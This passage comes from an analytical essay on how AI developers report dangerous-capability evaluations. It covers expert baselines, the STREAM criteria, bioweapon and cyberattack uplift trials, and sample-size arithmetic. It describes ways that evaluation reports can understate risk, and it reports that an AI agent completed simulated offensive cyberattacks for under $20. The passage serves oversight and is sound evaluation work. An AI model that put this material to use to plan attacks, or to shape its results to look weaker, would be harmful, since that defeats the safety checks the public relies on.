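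Developers should therefore publish the slope for any test with a budget, along with the list of methods. Requiring them to estimate the whole gap is harder to justify, because nobody has shown that such estimates are accurate. Researchers could check by asking developers to predict, when they release a model, the best score anyone will get from it on a named test within a year. Outside teams would then spend the year trying to beat the original score. If the predictions were usually within a few points, reports should include them. If they did no better than adding the same margin to every model's score, a standard margin would be simpler and harder to manipulate.

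A second group of experts could receive only the lists of methods and try to predict which models' scores would rise most. If they succeeded, the lists would be enough for expert readers, but legislators and journalists would still need a number.

Both experiments should include biology tests, because most of the recent measurements come from cybersecurity, software and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work. Results on biology question sets might resemble those on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra effort added about 12 points, or those on HealthBench, where it added almost nothing.

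## What a report must say about human expert baselines

A developer that compares its model with human experts must describe how testers elicited the best performance from both. A model with a small token budget may score below its real ability, and so may a virologist who has four minutes per question and no reason to try hard.

### Who to compare the model with

An expert score gives readers a familiar reference point and can help a developer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues call performance below expert level a natural threshold for ruling out risk. The developer can no longer make that argument once its model outscores the experts.

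A report can also compare the model with non-experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people in general, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. In a threat model about novices, these adults resemble the attacker, and experts resemble the adviser the attacker lacks. Suppose untrained adults average 15% on a troubleshooting test, experts 60% and the model 50%. The model could then answer many questions that the attacker couldn't. If the untrained adults had averaged 45%, the test would measure little that an attacker needs help with. Few developers will pay for both groups, and McCaslin and colleagues think experts are often the more informative choice for chemical and biological tests. Neither baseline shows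 how well people do with a model's help, which uplift trials measure.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM's group 5 sets out what a report must say about its human baseline, or about the lack of one.

| Criterion | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5.i-a The people | Their number and qualifications, and for experts the field and level of education or experience | How testers recruited them, and any likely bias, such as drawing everyone from one research group |
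| 5.i-b Their scores | Suitable statistics, such as the average | The uncertainty, a reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
| 5.i-c Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How testers motivated them, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| 5.ii-a No human baseline | A brief reason | Details that support the reason, such as the estimated cost |
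| 5.ii-b Another comparison | Some other way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

STREAM's invented example has 15 participants with PhDs and 4 to 28 years of experience. The developer found them through a contractor's network, referrals and recent papers, and 13 of the 15 were based in the United States. They had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI tools. They were paid $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. They averaged 62% on the full test. Microbiologists averaged 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivery, which shows readers where the sample is strong.

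The example also has weaknesses that a real report could avoid. It describes the participants as experts in synthetic biology and bioweapons development, but then says that few had worked directly on weapons. Fourteen of them rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher, but people paid to try hard have a reason to say they did. They also worked remotely, so the developer had to trust them not to use AI tools. That is a bigger problem in 2026 than when STREAM came out, because a participant who secretly consults a leading model raises the baseline and makes the tested model look weaker.

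STREAM accepts two main reasons for having no human baseline: it wasn't feasible, or it wouldn't have been informative. A baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety. At the rates in one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 people working for eight hours would cost $24,000 before bonuses, which is too little to justify a large AI company skipping the baseline. Legal obstacles can be more serious. In another invented example, US export controls would have required approvals that take 6 to 12 months. A baseline is uninformative if the test is trivially easy for people, or if weaker models have already far surpassed experts, as they have on a growing number of biology tests.

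### How a baseline can mislead

McCaslin and colleagues refer developers to a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues for guidance on running and reporting human baselines, and cite it for most of the faults that group 5 is meant to expose. Model reports have claimed scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Small samples, which are common in machine learning, give noisy averages. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers use a power calculation in advance to estimate how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size.

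A human baseline can also be flawed because of how people take the test. Benchmarks are usually written for models, so people may need a different interface, and testers sometimes shorten the test to save money. Participants' time, tools and pay also affect their scores.

| Fault | Likely effect on the expert score |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Too high or too low by chance |
| "Expert" left undefined | Impossible to judge |
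| Recruits from one laboratory or network | Depends on the laboratory |
| Questions outside a participant's specialty | Too low |
| Too little time, poor tools or weak incentives | Too low |
| A shorter or easier test than the model's | Usually too high |

A baseline that is too low makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wants to reassure the public has a reason to set the baseline too high, by recruiting exceptional people or choosing a demanding statistic. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, in a troubleshooting test of its gpt-oss model, used the 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs as the baseline. By the usual method of calculation, that figure lies between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it depends heavily on two people. Comparing a model with good experts is reasonable,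 since an attacker would want a good adviser. But a higher baseline makes it easier for a developer to claim that its model falls short, so a report should also give the average and the full spread of scores.

Specialty is harder to handle, because few biologists know a whole field. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider likely candidates for misuse, and each expert answered only questions suited to their own background. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, says that a score of 31% exceeds the median of those experts, but warns that this median doesn't come from the complete test. Most of the experts would probably have scored lower on the remaining questions, so few of them could match a model that scores 31% on the whole test. For a like-for-like comparison, testers can score the model on exactly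 the questions each expert answered and count how many experts it beats.

That count can still mislead if some people answered very few questions. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge. The model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. An expert who normally gets 30% of such questions right has a 9% chance of getting two out of two. If ten such experts each answered two questions, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got both right. Reports should therefore give the number of questions each person answered as well as the number of people.

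### The missing expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its six chemical and biological tests and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. The tests were an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three laboratory biology tests from FutureHouse, and the biology and chemistry parts of a benchmark on weapons-related knowledge. Readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than its predecessors on each test, but they couldn't tell whether its scores were low or whether the whole family was already good enough to cause concern.

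Reed and colleagues redrew the company's chart with expert scores from three published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so nobody could use these tests to argue that the model fell short of expert knowledge.

One of the comparisons was unfair to the experts because they had to identify every correct answer on the virology test, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 percentage points higher on the easier format, though the questions also differed slightly. If the experts had gained as much, their average would have been about 37% instead of 22%, and any lead Gemini had over them would have been much smaller. The experts in the three studies also worked under different conditions, so the six comparisons are not equally reliable.

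The redrawn chart shows that the developer needed some other argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't help someone make a weapon, such as evidence that written advice isn't enough for a novice. It doesn't show that the model could help. The reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 both included expert scores for the virology test. Google DeepMind reported statistical uncertainty better, as the only one of the three developers to give labelled confidence intervals for that test.

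### When models beat the experts

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. According to SecureBio, it was the second of the leading models to do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored higher than every expert on the tests of molecular biology (56.2%) and human pathogens (64.7%).

These tests aren't saturated, because GPT-5.5 got nearly half of the virology questions wrong, and a better model could score 70%. But both models would be above every expert, so a reader would have no human reference for the extra 18 points. An expert average of 22% is still worth printing because it shows that the model is well above the average expert, but it is a poor guide to how much further the model has gone.

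One response is to recruit more skilled people. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a task from Dyno Therapeutics in which participants study measurements of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences will perform and design new ones. Dyno had tested 57 people since 2018, whom Anthropic describes as being from the leading edge of the US labour market in machine learning and biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the model had a two-hour budget for using tools. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top score. Opus 5's average exceeded the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at predicting the strongest sequences.

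Reporting two human scores is more informative than reporting one average, and people and models had similar time limits. Anthropic also left the human scores out of a second version of the task, in which models had 24 hours and could study graded earlier attempts, because people never had those advantages. But the scores may mix two standards of expertise, since someone who took the test in 2018 had weaker software than someone who took it in 2026. Anthropic also mentions that participants had incentives but doesn't explain them. It calls the participants "candidates", which suggests that some were applying for jobs and had a strong reason to do well.

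### Harder tasks

Developers can also move to tasks that experts find difficult and whose results can be checked. One recent comparison used protein binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that laboratory tests confirmed 354 of 1,320 binders designed by Anthropic's models. On one target, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of designs by people who had entered a competition.

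The 40% result is more informative than a quiz score because it comes from physical experiments, but the comparison with humans is loose. In one set-up, the models had up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced Nvidia chips, while competition entrants may have had far less and may have varied widely in skill. A model report that used this result would need to give the entrants' computing budgets and experience so that readers could judge how much of the gap came from the model.

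OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card includes a different kind of hard task, Bio-Probe, which Turner describes. In it, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so the model can't have read them. Scores aren't capped at expert level, but they still need a comparison. Other biologists could forecast the same 21 results, and a simple rule that always gives the average success rate would be a useful minimum. With so few results, only a large gap between the model and these baselines would mean much.

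Expert scores become more expensive as tasks get longer. SecureBio's ABLE, a set of nine tasks on the use of biological AI tools, has expert baselines for only three. For Opus 5, Anthropic had no human scores for predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble, and compared the model with ESM-2, an existing protein model, instead. Opus 5 did better than ESM-2 using reasoning alone. This shows that Opus 5 can add something to a tool biologists already have, but not whether it outperforms a specialist using that tool. Anthropic states in the card that no human baseline is available but doesn't explain why, so the card would get no credit under 5.ii-a.

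A model's failure on a harder task is weak evidence that it can't help a beginner. Harder tasks can therefore replace the old tests more easily for advanced threats, such as new weapons, than for threats from novices who need help with routine steps.

### Comparison with earlier models

Comparing a model with its predecessors takes little work, and a developer can give them all the same questions and tools. It also reveals sudden jumps in performance. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version. But readers can't tell from either figure whether the model matches a working chemist.

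This approach is most justified for models with public weights, where the developer wants to know how much danger a release would add to what attackers can already get. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. It then scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. It generally beat rival open models, but usually by a small margin. The team didn't give those rivals the same training and acknowledged that this understated their potential. That flaw overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer direction for an error.

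OpenAI had no human baseline for the cyberattack tasks it used to test gpt-oss, so it compared the model with o3 instead. It wrote that it expected a professional to solve all the simulated networks and most of the shorter challenges. That expectation is plausible, but a reader can't check it. Results from a handful of professionals attempting a sample of the tasks would have been better evidence.

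Relying on earlier models for comparison has a serious drawback, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". Suppose experts average 40% on a test, a developer's first model scores 25%, and each new model gains five points. The fourth successor scores 45%, more than the experts, although every report could truthfully describe a small improvement over the previous model.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows why a report should compare a model with both other models and human experts. On the virology and human pathogen tests, this programming model did no better than other open models, but it scored roughly as well as the human experts. Someone who saw only the comparison with other models would find the result reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a similar pattern on the human pathogen test. One percentage point separated the top five models, so a developer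 could call its model typical of the field, even though the field had outscored the experts.

Comparisons between the newest models need the same care. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". This helps a reader who has already judged the earlier models' risk, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was right. Refusals can also distort the ranking. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

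A detailed comparison can rest on very few trials. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in work relevant to novel weapons, partly because of a 24-hour protein-design exercise with a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run these experiments at scale. Three runs are weak evidence that Opus 5 is less capable, and that ranking is reassuring only if Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 correctly.

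Developers could keep one old model, whose risk is no longer in serious dispute, as a permanent reference. Each report would give that model's score beside those of the newest predecessor and the experts, so readers could see how much scores had changed since the old model as well as since the last one. The developer would have to rerun the old model whenever it changed the test or the tools, as OpenAI's correction for web search showed.

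### Expert panels

A developer can ask experts which scores would worry them instead of measuring how the experts themselves score. STREAM's example uses a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. After three rounds, eight independent biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and that anything above 65% would be highly concerning. They think a model above 65% might be able to guide a moderately skilled attacker through the hardest parts of modifying a pathogen.

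A threshold set by an expert panel doesn't rise when rival models improve, and it can be higher than the best human score. However, the experts must guess how a test score translates into help for an attacker, and they may agree because they share the same mistaken assumption. A report should therefore give each expert's first estimate as well as the final consensus, and state whether the experts had seen the questions. They should set the thresholds before anyone sees the new model's scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, lists calibrating baselines among the tasks to complete before a test begins.

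When a model has outscored every expert on a test that still matters, a panel is the best replacement for the expert baseline, but only if someone checks the panel's pass marks against real outcomes. Researchers could ask a panel to predict, from benchmark scores alone, how much several older models would help novices in the laboratory, and then compare the predictions with the results of uplift trials. If the panel couldn't tell the helpful models from the unhelpful ones, a pass mark it set, such as 65%, would deserve no more weight than one the developer chose.

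## What a report must say about uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing participants who have the model with a control group who don't. Benchmark scores, human baselines and expert panels don't measure this directly. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the model.

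The task has to be a safe stand-in, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Participants might write a plan, grow harmless cells or break into a simulated computer network. The researchers should pre-register the outcome they will measure, such as the share of participants who finish, so that they can't switch to a more convenient one later.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also having the model attempt the task alone. Without that condition, readers can't tell whether the participants contributed anything or just copied the model's answer. And if the model can do the whole task unaided, a trial with people who use it poorly will understate the danger.

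### Ratio or difference

Suppose each group has 40 people. Four people in the control group succeed (10%), and ten in the group with AI do (25%). The ratio is 2.5, and the difference is 15 percentage points. The ratio measures how much the model multiplies one attacker's chances, while the difference gives the share of attackers who would succeed only with the model's help. If 1,000 people tried, about 150 more would succeed. A rise from 0.2% to 0.5% has the same ratio but would add only three.

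Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units. They suggest planning trials to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. But if the control group scores more than 20%, even a perfect score in the other group can't produce a fivefold ratio.

The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because that means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as infinite uplift and a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial the control group may have failed by chance. If unaided people succeed 5% of the time, the chance that none of ten succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reports should therefore give the raw results for both groups so that readers can calculate either measure.

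### What the proposals ask developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues include an appendix in STREAM with provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run such trials in chemistry and biology.

| Topic | What to report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How the developer chose it, why it measured success that way, whether experts advised, and what the task leaves out | A task lasting two days can't show what people would learn in months |
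| Participants | What "novice" means, how the developer recruited people, their education and experience, and how large an effect the sample could reveal | A company's own staff may be more skilled than attackers, and may share answers |
| Control group | How testers limited and monitored AI use, and any notable breaches | Search engines now include AI answers, and people can use a chatbot at home |
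| AI training | What training participants received and how much they had used AI before | Untrained people may not know they can upload a photo of a failed experiment |
| Model | Which models, with which safeguards, tools and scaffolding | Refusals or an awkward interface can hide the model's ability |

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. A bonus for success makes volunteers try as hard as a committed attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Training everyone to use AI reduces differences in skill, but training only the group with the model might also teach that group some biology, which would exaggerate the model's effect. No design avoids every problem, so McCaslin and colleagues mostly ask developers to disclose their choices rather than prescribing them.

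Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, are more prescriptive. Their framework covers trials of AI in any field and has 33 guidelines under five principles:

- **Construct validity.** The outcome measures the ability that the researchers claim to measure.
- **Internal validity.** The AI caused the difference between the groups.
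- **External validity.** The researchers state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
- **Statistical conclusion validity.** The data are strong enough to support the claimed effect, and the researchers express its uncertainty.
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification.** Other people can check the work.

The last principle has four levels. At Level 1, researchers disclose whether and how they followed each practice, such as pre-registration. At Level 2, they share their data, code and materials. At Level 3, an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code works. At Level 4, other people rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or repeat the trial with new participants. Studies that satisfy more levels can support stronger claims.

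This ladder fits weapons trials badly. A developer can't publish participants' plans for acquiring a pathogen, so it would be stuck at Level 1 even if a government institute had checked everything. For these trials, an attestation would be a better second step than public data. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest something similar for the planning stage, where government AI institutes would keep a secure register of trial designs and review them before data collection.

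The proposals also differ on how much evidence a claim needs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Kelly and colleagues want a threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about false negatives, since missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They would keep 0.05 but make trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters.

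For dangerous capabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. The stricter significance level suits a company claiming that its product makes workers faster, but it makes it easier for a company to present its model as harmless, because fewer worrying results would count as significant. Both groups ask for effect sizes and confidence intervals, which matter more than either cut-off. Kelly and colleagues admit that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines makes studies better.

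For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Of the nine problems they describe, the one most specific to AI is that the model can change during the trial. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before and had no way to get the earlier version back. Others complained about reporting. One said it is often hard to learn from a model card what the researchers did, including whether participants had "a day to do the task" or a week.

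The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to recruit more.

### Anthropic's planning trial for Claude 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one of the best-known uplift trials by a developer. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 people each, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps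 of acquisition. Anthropic says it compares the model with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

The control group averaged about 25%, and the group with Opus 4 about 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated from a simple model of biological risk that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it could not rule out dangerous uplift. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, according to its *System card*.

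If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8 instead of 2.53. A shift of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance in a group of nine. If individual scores typically varied by 15 points around the average, the standard error would be 15 / √9, or 5 points. A confidence interval for the ratio would keep readers from concluding that the model had passed just because 2.53 is below 2.8.

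No result in this trial could have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of five, because the control group averaged 25% and even a perfect score would be only four times that. A reader who knows the control score can see this, and might ask for a cut-off in percentage points or a harder rubric on which unaided people score lower.

It is also unclear how well a written plan represents the threat. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful about paper exercises. A good plan may be useless to someone who can't work in a laboratory, in which case the trial would overstate the risk. But a real attacker would have more than two days to learn from the model, so the trial could also understate it. McCaslin and colleagues think the trial could provide valuable information, but may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the method. The most useful additions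 would be a sample from the rubric, a statement of whether the graders knew which plans had AI help, and anonymized scores for each participant.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed one uplift trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI and Meta had done some work on uplift, but Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the existing company studies, including Anthropic's, for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

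### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to the one Righetti imagined in 2024. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

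An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, and only 4 of its 76 members later admitted to occasional use. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

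The pre-registered main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people succeeded, the trial provides very little information about the effect on this outcome. The data are consistent with the model cutting people's chances by three quarters and with it more than doubling them.

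By less demanding measures, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people took part in all of them, but nearly all favor the AI group.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold.) For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered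 one because the team chose it afterwards. The two results don't conflict, since their intervals overlap almost completely.

Mid-2025 models most likely gave novices a modest benefit, but the intervals that Hong and colleagues published do not justify concluding either that the models helped or that they didn't. A report that omitted the intervals could lead readers to either conclusion, depending on whether it gave only the figure of 1.4 or said only that the difference was not significant.

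The paper also discloses several facts that limit the result. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps with either. The available models changed during the trial, with GPT-5 released two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Participants may not have got the most from the models, since two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, so the paper warns against treating its estimate as a worst case.

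The team also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended but before anyone knew which participants belonged to which group, and it reported the change. Without knowing the timing, a reader could reasonably suspect that the researchers had lowered the mark to suit the result.

### How many people a trial needs

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. If those rates were right, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. The true rate in the control group was far lower than either forecast, so the trial was much too small for the effect it was meant to detect.

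The probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size is called its power. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people each group needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The values of z depend on how strict the test is and how much power the researchers want. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives

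n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

A trial would need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A one-sided test like theirs, which looks only for a benefit, would need about 250 per group. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the effect and the standard of proof. The figures are approximate, and exact tests need somewhat more people when successes are rare.

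| Standard of proof | Doubling (to 13.2%) | Tripling (to 19.8%) | Fivefold (to 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 320 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.5% level, as Kelly and colleagues propose, 80% power | 540 | 170 | 55 |
| 5% level, 95% power, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose | 525 | 165 | 55 |

With 76 people in its smaller group, the trial was therefore too small to detect a doubling but large enough, by either proposal, to detect a fivefold uplift. Its confidence interval stops at 2.62, so a fivefold effect is very unlikely. This could partly reassure a government worried only about very large effects, at least about mid-2025 models and novices like those in the trial.

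Larger trials would be expensive. At 39 sessions of four hours, two groups of 320 people would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. Researchers can learn more from fewer people by choosing a task that a reasonable share of the control group can finish, or by recording how far each person got. Hong and colleagues got most of their evidence that AI helps by recording participants' progress. Kelly and colleagues also recommend that researchers test the whole procedure on a pilot group and report what they changed. That helps only if the pilot is large enough, since Hong and colleagues ran pilots and still overestimated how well their participants would do.

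A model report should state the smallest effect that its trial had a good chance of detecting, and compare it with the smallest effect that would worry the developer. If the smallest detectable effect is the larger of the two, a result of no significant uplift gives readers almost no information. A developer that planned its trial properly will already have calculated the smallest detectable effect.

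### RAND's cyber trial and its follow-up

RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks, each covering an operation from start to finish. Half of the participants could use leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

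The researchers generally found no significant uplift in completing the attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this wasn't significant either. AI helped most with the first steps, which suggests that it mainly got beginners started.

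An uplift as large as 18 percentage points may still be due to chance. Suppose a trial had 40 novices in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points. The result would not be statistically significant, but most of the interval would cover worrying levels of uplift. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that AI doesn't help novice hackers should give the interval and the number of novices.

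The disclosure about refusals matters even more. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured models with at least some safeguards working, and may understate how much the models could help without them. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, switched the classifiers off. Readers who didn't know this might conclude from the two trials that AI is less useful in cyberattacks than in biology, when safeguards could explain part of the gap.

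A follow-up published within a month, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges.

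This was not an uplift trial, because it had no participants and no control group. It resembles the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That seems a fair inference about the challenges, but it is less certain for real networks, which have defenders. The researchers say that tests will need to include defenders.

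The follow-up doesn't show why the results changed so much, because its models were newer and also worked as agents that could run commands themselves, while participants in the first trial had used chatbots. If RAND had run the 2025 models as agents too, readers could tell how much of the danger existed during the original trial. If those agents had succeeded, the finding of no significant uplift would have applied to only one way of using the models. A report on a trial should therefore state exactly how people used the AI and how the model performed on the task alone.

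### Rigour against speed

Kelly and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues, and the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study all want AI to adopt some of the discipline of well-run medical trials. This matters because governments and companies may rely on uplift trials when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and a small or badly run trial can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

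The common reply is that models change faster than anyone can run such trials. Hong and colleagues finished work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time several developers had released better models. RAND's trial took nine months from first participant to publication, and RAND's own researchers overtook it four weeks later. Kelly and colleagues concede that AI develops faster than conventional experiments can follow, and that their guidelines may be too demanding for small teams. A company with only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it would find it close to impossible to run an eight-week laboratory trial.

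Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to model statistically how uplift varies with benchmark scores, which are cheaper to obtain than trial results. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying. However, few comparable trials exist, and a formula based on a handful of them would be little better than a guess. Hong and colleagues also found that models with excellent benchmark scores gave novices only modest help, so the link between scores and uplift may be weak.

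A developer could also keep the task and the procedure, and recruit only a new AI group for each new model. That would halve the number of participants. But comparing the new group with an old control group gives up the benefit of random assignment, and the control group's results go out of date as the internet and people's skills change. A developer could repeat the full trial once a year and use the smaller version in between, as long as it told readers which version produced each result.

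Speed is a good reason to run smaller or less frequent trials, but developers should still report the number of participants, the time they had and the control group's score, which takes a few minutes. Paskov and colleagues also argue that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, and outsiders can combine studies only if each one includes those facts.

*Section 2*, a published set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and people with an agentic version of the model averaged 0.68. The ratio is 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials used different tasks, and their control scores limit the ratio to about four, so the similar ratios don't show that the models are equally dangerous.

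According to the same notes, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. That shows a clear improvement between models, but readers need the control group's figure to judge how much either model helps. They would also want to know how many critical failures a plan can contain and still work, since an attacker whose plan has four fatal errors may be no closer to success than one whose plan has seven.

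Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Skipping a new trial can be reasonable in such a case, but the conclusion then depends on a trial of an earlier model, or on no trial at all. The card should name the last model Anthropic tested with human participants, give the date and main result of that trial, and explain why the result still applies. Given RAND's experience, the explanation should also cover whether the new model can do the task without human help.

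## What a report must say about statistical uncertainty

Benchmark scores, like uplift trial results, vary by chance. Readers need to know how much they vary before comparing a score with a threshold, an expert average or an earlier model's score.

### Questions, runs and graders

The choice of questions is one source of noise. An 80-question virology test contains only a few of the questions its designers could have written, and those few may happen to suit the model. The model's output is also partly random, so the model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Graders, whether people or models, make mistakes too.

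Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

Var = (V_q + V_r / K) / n

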